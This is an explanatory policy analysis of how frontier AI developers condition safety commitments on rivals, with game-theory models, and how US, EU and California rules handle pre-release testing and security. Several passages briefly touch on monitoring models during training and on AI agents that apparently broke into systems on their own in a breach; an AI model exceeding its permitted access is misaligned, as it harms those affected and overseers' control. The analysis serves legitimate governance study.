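A developer that holds back a dangerous model may achieve little if a rival releases a similar one a month later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow for this in their frameworks. Anthropic lists situations in which it will do more because of what rivals do, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly describe when they may do less.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

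Appendix A of version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic describes them as "necessarily high-level and limited". It expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies, and that it will use its best judgment in those cases.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
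| Anthropic leads clearly | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in line with its recommendations to the industry | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it has caught up |
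| One competitor has a better measure | Strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A "highly capable" model is one that has passed the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise to delay covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone design a new weapon.

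In the first scenario, Anthropic can use its lead to work on safety. If it were eight months ahead and thought a lead stopped being significant at three months, it could delay for up to five months. The promise would then lapse even if the risk was still not contained. Anthropic may already meet half of the condition, since it declared in November that it had reached the threshold, based on models it expects to build. It could hardly claim to meet the other half, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an automated AI researcher, because OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated September 21, 2026, includes building one in the first of the company's three main goals.

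The second scenario requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic thought each was 80 percent likely to have the risk contained, the chance that all four did would be 41 percent (0.8⁴, assuming independence).

The commitment has a large gap because Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic gives this same situation as its reason for avoiding unilateral promises. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

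The third scenario is the easiest to imagine. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) describes how OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Classifiers sample every token the model produces and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this system worked significantly better than its own monitoring, and could run it at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a serious attempt to match it, but could keep training and releasing models in the meantime.

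### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 15, 2025) deals with a rival that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that type of danger, but only if:

- it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened
- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
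- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to validate this

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still linking to its April 2025 announcement of Version 2 when it rated Astra as Critical on September 1.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The magazine quoted the shorter wording from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released, and OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm that such a system exists.

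The last condition requires very little if the rival has almost no safeguards, since a filter that stops one harmful request in ten is more protective than no filter. The condition on overall risk offers better protection, because if the rival has a million users and OpenAI has hundreds of millions, OpenAI could add a lot of risk by weakening its filters, even though a less safe product is already available.

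OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how rivals protect their models. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to that judgment, so a careless rival could make the group more willing to accept a given set of safeguards without OpenAI announcing it publicly.

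Google DeepMind considers other developers' models as part of its ordinary decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models among the considerations. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also judge its protection of model weights adequate if this matches what others apply to similar models, even if it is below the level that the framework recommends. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to remain more protective than its careless rival.

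A high standard of evidence makes OpenAI's clause stricter and Anthropic's looser. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only if it is very sure that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it is very sure that its rivals are careful.

### Marginal risk and the extra approval

All three companies use some form of marginal-risk reasoning, in which a developer considers only the risk its model adds beyond what other developers' models already create. This makes sense if a user refused by one model can turn to another, but it can also leave nobody responsible for the total risk.

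Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and together these models create a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic attack. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use the other four and the chance stays at 10 percent. Each company can correctly claim that its marginal risk is zero, although the chance would fall to zero if all five withdrew.

The reasoning is much weaker for misaligned systems, because one company's dangerous model does not make another's less dangerous. If two companies each run a model with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.75 percent. The second company adds 4.75 points, nearly as much as if it were alone. Google DeepMind's framework is consistent with this, since it lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration for misuse but not for misalignment or automated research.

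Anthropic has a special procedure for such arguments. If it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, its Risk Report has to cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
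- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, instead of only receiving it afterwards.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What careless rivals can help justify | Lower safeguards for that danger | Accepting the remaining risk of misuse, or security below the recommended level | Going ahead although industry-wide risk is high |
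| Minimum protection | More than the rival's | For security, may match similar models | Its own plans, such as ASL-3 protections |
| Public explanation | Required | Not required by this clause | Required in the Risk Report |
| Who approves | Chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" | Board and Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

Anthropic's procedure is the most demanding of the three because two further bodies can refuse approval. But Anthropic does not say how it distinguishes a major role from a minor one. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally approves Risk Reports with the chief executive, also interprets the policy and so might be the one who decides whether further approval is needed.

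### The change of February 2026

Before February 24, 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. A footnote made an exception, which GovAI says widened over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, in October 2024, it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

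GovAI therefore considers all of the old commitments conditional in principle. The starting point has changed, however. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. That uncertainty used to favour strong safeguards and now favours weaker ones.

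Anthropic mainly argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company paused to make its models safer and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

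Anthropic also said in its announcement that the old policy had not worked as intended. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk and still were not clearly dangerous, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

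The argument depends on whether Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the competition. A company that keeps up with careless rivals can do safety research on the most capable models and influence policy, but it also gives those rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic explains the benefit at length but says little about the harm.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different defence. He thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds might have forced the company to stop development for years, at enormous cost and with little benefit to the public, so he felt strong pressure to conclude that models fell short. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, however. He also expected that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. In his view, a proposal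 that everyone stop is more credible when it comes from a company with a good chance of winning the race.

Critics objected that the earlier policy had read as an unconditional promise. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described it as binding, and another wrote that people had based career decisions on it. If Anthropic's leaders could drop the promise whenever they thought a pause unwise, it depended on their opinion, a condition the policy had not mentioned. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. Other critics argued that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that keeps pace with careless rivals may no longer be careful.

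The footnote supports Karnofsky's view that the promise always had a condition, but the critics have the better argument about how Anthropic presented it. Hiding the condition was also bad strategy. A conditional promise can encourage rivals to be careful only if they know that the company's actions depend on theirs, and few people would look for that condition in a footnote.

GovAI's assessment was negative at first and became more positive. GovAI thinks Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still defends the release would get less attention. GovAI also worries that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. But it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it prefers honesty about this to a promise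 the company would not keep. It welcomes Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards at similar cost, and encourages other companies to copy it.

GovAI adds that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. These steps would be a small burden and would not let a rival get far ahead, so the collective-action argument is no reason to avoid them. GovAI thinks the same argument means Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since Anthropic believes that companies cannot solve the problem alone.

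### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when it makes sense for a developer to hold back a risky model. Two developers each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release such a model or hold it back until it is safer. The table gives one developer's scores, and the game is the same for the other. The scores are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit and safety.

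| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer releases | 2 in one case, 4 in the other | 1 |

Suppose the developer thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, and a developer that releases alone scores 2. Holding back gives an expected score of 3*p*, and releasing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 50 percent. In this case the developers mainly need confidence in each other. Clear public statements might be enough, because neither gains by releasing if it expects the other to hold back.

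If a developer that releases alone scores 4, releasing gives an expected score of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. That is one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore release and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Public statements of good intentions don't help, because a developer that believes them still does better by releasing.

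A conditional promise can change this second case. Suppose the first developer can see what the rival has done before acting, and has bound itself to hold back if the rival does and to release if the rival releases. The rival can no longer release alone, so it gets 3 if it holds back and 1 if it releases. It therefore holds back, and so does the first developer.

This works perfectly only if the promise is certain to hold and the first developer always sees the truth. Let *k* be the chance that the first developer keeps its promise, and assume that it releases if it doesn't. Let *q* be the chance that it notices if the rival releases, and *f* the chance of a false alarm, in which it wrongly believes that the rival has released. The rival then expects:

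- 3*k*(1 − *f*) if it holds back
- 1 + 3*k*(1 − *q*) if it releases

Holding back is at least as good for the rival as releasing if *k*(*q* − *f*) ≥ 1/3. Suppose the first developer would notice 80 percent of releases (*q* = 0.8) and have false alarms 20 percent of the time (*f* = 0.2). The rival should then hold back if it thinks the promise is at least 56 percent likely to hold (*k* ≥ 0.56). If the first developer would notice only half of all releases, with the same rate of false alarms, even a completely reliable promise would not give the rival enough reason to hold back.

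An announced product is easy to notice, but a developer could secretly use a dangerous model for its own research, or release one with weaker safeguards than it claims. The existing promises are also not binding in the sense of the game. Anthropic can change its policy without notice, so a rival that held back because of Appendix A could not count on the promise lasting. Karnofsky thought that these clauses signalled Anthropic's intentions, but that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

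The prospects are better if the developers expect to play again. Each can then hold back until the other releases, and release in every round after that. When releasing alone scores 4, a developer that releases first gains one point now and loses two in each later round, so holding back is at least as good if the chance of another round is always at least one third. But a company that believes whoever first automates AI research will stay ahead permanently may think the next round will hardly matter.

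Conditional commitments may not influence some rivals. Karnofsky thought that certain companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If such a company would rather have everyone release than have everyone hold back, a competitor's promise to hold back if it does gives it no reason to do so. Its incentives would have to change, for instance through a law or pressure from customers.

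### Evidence about rivals

These clauses work only if developers have trustworthy information that their rivals have good reason to hide. Anthropic needs to know how close others are to automating research and how well they contain the risk, including for models they have not released. OpenAI needs to know what safeguards a rival uses, and Google DeepMind needs to know how well others protect their weights. Companies' own statements are weak evidence, because a company might exaggerate its safeguards to reassure its rivals.

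Outside evaluators could supply better evidence. METR, for example, is an embedded evaluator at Anthropic and a pilot assessor at OpenAI. With both companies' permission, an evaluator in that position could answer a narrow question, such as whether each has a model past an agreed threshold, without revealing to either how the other built its models. The evaluator would need to have examined internal models, because testing only released products could miss an unreleased model past the threshold.

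Competitors would also need the answer quickly. Anthropic can take up to six months between Risk Reports, and a lead could disappear in that time. Evaluators' reports may also omit what a rival needs, because companies redact information that could help competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's October study. A short, standardised finding that both sides had agreed to publish would avoid some of these problems.

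Security audits could show Google DeepMind how its security compares with other developers', which it can hardly judge from public statements. They also help establish whether a developer's lead is real. If a thief has copied Anthropic's weights, Anthropic may believe it is a year ahead of everyone while an unknown competitor already has the same model.

The security a developer needs can depend on its rivals. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models past its automated-research threshold against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Parties bound by such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. A reliable agreement could therefore make security cheaper and restraint easier, but only if outsiders could verify that its members kept to it.

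Developers also need to measure the same things. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed common capability thresholds, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. It decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, and suggests using perplexity with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. But it has left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass the check. Perplexity also does not measure a company's safeguards, so it could replace only part of an outside evaluation.

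Misjudging a competitor would cause different harm under each clause. OpenAI might weaken its filters because it wrongly thought a rival had none, while Anthropic might delay a model because it overestimated its lead. A rival could easily make such a mistake. Anthropic made two statements in November about its automated-research threshold, and someone who read only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

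The first developer in the game scores 4 instead of 3 if a false alarm leads it to release, so it has a motive to believe false alarms and should not be the only judge of whether its rival has broken the deal. The two developers could agree to give the accused company a few days to respond and have an evaluator settle the facts, although the first developer would lose time if the accusation were true.

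### Mutual waiting, outsiders and competition law

If two developers each promise to hold back once the other does, both can keep releasing models indefinitely without breaking their promises. Suppose three companies adopt Appendix A as their only rule. They are about equally advanced, and none can yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. Because none has a clear lead or faces only careful competitors, Appendix A lets all three release. They could avoid this by agreeing to start holding back on a set date and to continue until an evaluator reports that one of them has stopped. They would then hold back by default, as Anthropic did under its old policy.

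The more careful companies slow down, the more a developer outside the agreement gains by catching up. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with staff three industry proposals for pacing AI, and stressed how difficult it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

The members don't necessarily need everyone to join. If the nearest outsider is a year behind, they can hold back for several months and still be ahead. The agreement could, for instance, end the delay when an evaluator finds that an outsider is within three months of them. That would be more useful than Anthropic's second scenario, in which the promise lapses if one competitor is careless, regardless of how long the careful ones could wait without losing their lead.

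If an outsider publishes its model's weights, anyone can test the model, so OpenAI could easily confirm that it was dangerous and lacked comparable safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies, so a developer could cite the same model for years to justify weaker safeguards. But the marginal-risk argument should become less persuasive as newer models surpass the published one, because the newer models could help an attacker in ways that the old one could not.

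Several developers have signed a joint pledge at the White House, but it binds only the signatories. Government measures can also apply to companies that refuse to join. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

Competition law can limit what developers agree among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar ban. A company that decides by itself to match a rival's published safeguards has not made an agreement, but two companies that promise each other to delay their next models have made one, and a regulator could see it as a plan to restrict supply. The conditional promise in the game looks like an agreement because it is binding and the rival responds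 to it, which are also the reasons it works.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. European law can exempt agreements whose benefits to consumers outweigh the restriction, but the companies have to prove that the benefits are large enough.

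Developers can reduce the legal risk by agreeing on common tests and safeguards instead of release dates. They can also let evaluators publish findings about each company, so rivals do not have to exchange confidential plans. In the United States, they can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a proposal. An agreement to delay releases would carry much less legal risk if a law required or expressly allowed it.

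## Joint pledges, government testing and law

At the White House on September 29, 2026, six companies pledged to control their models more closely and to let outsiders check the controls. They did not promise to delay any model, so the pledge should cause them little trouble under competition law. News reports use two titles for the document, *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* and *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The first reflects an order President Trump signed the same day that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

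### Who signed the Joint Commitment

Trump signed alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The most notable companies not to sign were Microsoft and Amazon, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both companies had joined the White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul pledges of 2024. Unlike the Seoul pledges, this pledge has only US-based signatories.

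The idea came from Zuckerberg, who had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Huang gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text. A pledge that one signatory drafts within days will probably contain little that the others find hard to accept. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

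### Four layers of control

The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
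2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Banks organise their risk management in a similar way, with one group running the controls, another checking them, and auditors reporting to the board. But a bank's supervisor also has rules about what counts as adequate controls. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor compares the controls with what the company intended. If a company designs a filter to stop 90 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and the auditor finds that it does, the filter is operating as intended. No signatory has to let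 the auditor judge whether the other 10 percent is too many.

The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for example, so he can replace directors who displease him, even if they have no other ties to the company.

The pledge is stronger than the developers' own frameworks in one respect. Most commitments in those frameworks start only when the company decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The pledge's four layers apply to any company that trains and deploys frontier models, so a signatory can't avoid them by concluding that its latest model falls just short of a threshold. They also cover training, when a dangerous model may already be able to do harm.

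### The deadlines of December and January

The September text contained no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and left the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day window to decide how the government should handle the technology. The window closes around February 12, 2027.

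The force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, one of the force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but at that first meeting they did not discuss new laws or rules that would let them punish either.

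On December 3 the force met the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement. The last column of this table shows how far an outsider could check each one.

| Date | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether a team exists, but not whether anyone listens to it |
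| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it |

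The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It also presents the January board meeting as an obligation, but the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet. A company could therefore miss the January date and still claim to have kept its commitment.

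The first deadline is tight for any company that doesn't already work with an outside evaluator. There are 19 working days between the meeting and December 31, not counting Christmas Day. Few organisations can judge frontier models, and companies in a hurry will tend to hire whoever is available. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators such as METR, so they may be able to meet the deadline without hiring anyone new.

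*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December but have no deadline for the auditor to finish, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient, but it puts an association of developers between the government and the individual companies it is trying to hold to their commitments.

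### What a signatory could still do

Signatories did not promise to wait for an auditor's findings before releasing a model, or to hold back a model if its controls failed. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a new model a week later, and learn from the auditor in June that its monitoring had never worked properly. It would still have kept every promise that had a deadline. It would have to fix the problem, but it could keep selling the model in the meantime. The White House pledges of 2023 also lacked both commitments.

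The pledge also contains little about security. The first layer mainly covers models breaking into other people's systems rather than people breaking in to steal the model. The companies name no security standard, such as RAND's SL3, that an auditor could use to determine which attackers to plan for. In 2023, companies had at least promised to invest in protecting their unreleased model weights.

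The third gap is the lack of a penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Other laws might fill part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned might be an easy case. Shareholders can sue over false statements. But both remedies require a clearly false statement, which is hard to prove when a company has not specified the standard it claims to meet. Duball also notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.

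In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the pledge in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Both views are reasonable. The pledge creates jobs and committees that some signatories lacked, and a board will find it harder to ignore an auditor's warning when it receives one in writing. But as a commitment to evaluation and security before release, the pledge is weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised on their own.

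### Thirty days for the government

The Trump administration has a separate arrangement for testing models before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as a return to a policy he had ended. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's order, which required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

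The new order creates a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers can give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before release, but the agencies get no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that European rules set for most evaluations, but it is the maximum under the order, so the access period could be much shorter.

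On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement.

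Export controls are an effective way to put pressure on AI developers because a company that sells access to a model over the internet has foreign customers from the first day. If the government can restrict those sales, it doesn't need a law about AI testing. A developer that declines a voluntary review therefore has to consider how the Commerce Department might respond, and may well decide it has little choice but to agree.

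In one way this is harder on developers than ordinary licensing, where an applicant usually knows which rules apply, what evidence to submit, how long the decision will take and where to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Without it, outsiders can't tell which models are covered, what the agencies test, or what result would lead them to intervene. A developer can't promise the public that it will meet an unpublished standard, and the public can't tell whether a model released on time passed a hard test, passed an easy one or wasn't tested.

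Government testing has advantages over any company promise. Agencies don't depend on developers for money, and they can compare a model with classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that METR cannot see. If an agency found that a model could attack a particular military system, it could tell the developer privately. But that secrecy would also protect an agency that had tested badly or acted for political reasons.

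### The European code

The European Union comes closest to legally requiring outside testing of models before release. Its AI Act applies to companies anywhere that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

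The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not accept the White House pledge, which Meta's chief executive drafted.

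Under the code, a developer goes ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. As part of the assessment, it has to get qualified independent evaluators to test the model as well as its own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is about as safe as, or safer than, a comparable model that has already gone through the process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

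The second exception deals sensibly with the shortage of evaluators. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets a developer skip an outside test if none is "available and feasible", whereas the code requires the developer to have searched for an evaluator. The search leaves evidence, and an evaluator who was free at the time can tell the Commission that the developer did not contact them.

The difference matters for the model discussed earlier, which could help a biology graduate spread a known pathogen. None of the three companies' frameworks would require an outsider to test it. But all three have signed the code, so to sell the model in Europe, the companies would have to find an outside evaluator or show that an exception applied.

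On security, a signatory must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, and the goal must take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do soon. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. An appendix lists defences, most of which a company can replace with others that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would gain a thief very little. A company has five days to report the theft of a covered model's weights.

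The developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, although it can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the developer ordinarily decides whether to release the model, and the regulator reviews that decision afterwards.

The European system differs in the powers it gives the regulator. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, 3 percent is $1.2 billion. Because these powers are new, developers' lawyers still have to guess how strictly the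 Commission will interpret words such as "acceptable" and "qualified".

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, takes a lighter approach. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it uses third parties in those assessments, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

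SB 53 does not require outside testing or a minimum level of security. A developer could meet its duty to disclose by writing that it involved no third parties and protects its model weights with a few passwords. The law relies on the embarrassment of disclosing such weak practices to deter developers from adopting them.

The California law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company breaks a promise in that document, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary commitment legally binding without requiring legislators to decide what a good commitment is. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of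 a material change.

A $1 million penalty is small for a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The lawsuit, the documents disclosed in it and the effect on customers would probably hurt the company much more.

As a side effect of the clause, a company that makes firmer promises can more easily break the law. A careful lawyer would advise writing "may" instead of "will", and developers seem to have followed similar advice. OpenAI covers legal compliance in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and makes its more ambitious promises in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. A court might have to decide whether the stronger document also counts as the company's framework under SB 53. If it doesn't, only the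 weaker promises are enforceable under the law.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so people who suffer harm must use other laws. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite the frontier transparency act to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

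SB 53 may not last in its present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to look for conflicts between state AI laws and national policy and to challenge such laws in court. Some members of Congress have tried to override state rules altogether. Congress has not yet agreed on a replacement, and Johnson said in September that an earlier House report on AI legislation was obsolete.

### Proposals to go further

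OpenAI published a plan for a federal law in June 2026, the same week as Trump's order and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI wants "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns recent and pending state laws into national ones. This would spare developers from following several sets of rules. But a national copy of SB 53 would keep that law's main weakness, which is that it neither requires anyone to test a model nor gives anyone the power to block its release.

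Another proposal is a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that trade for the public generally have to join FINRA and pay for it. It writes rules, examines its members and punishes those that break them, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body of this kind could pay specialists more than the government does and update its tests faster than Congress can. Members would fund it collectively, so no developer could choose its own examiner or cut the pay of one who wrote a harsh report.

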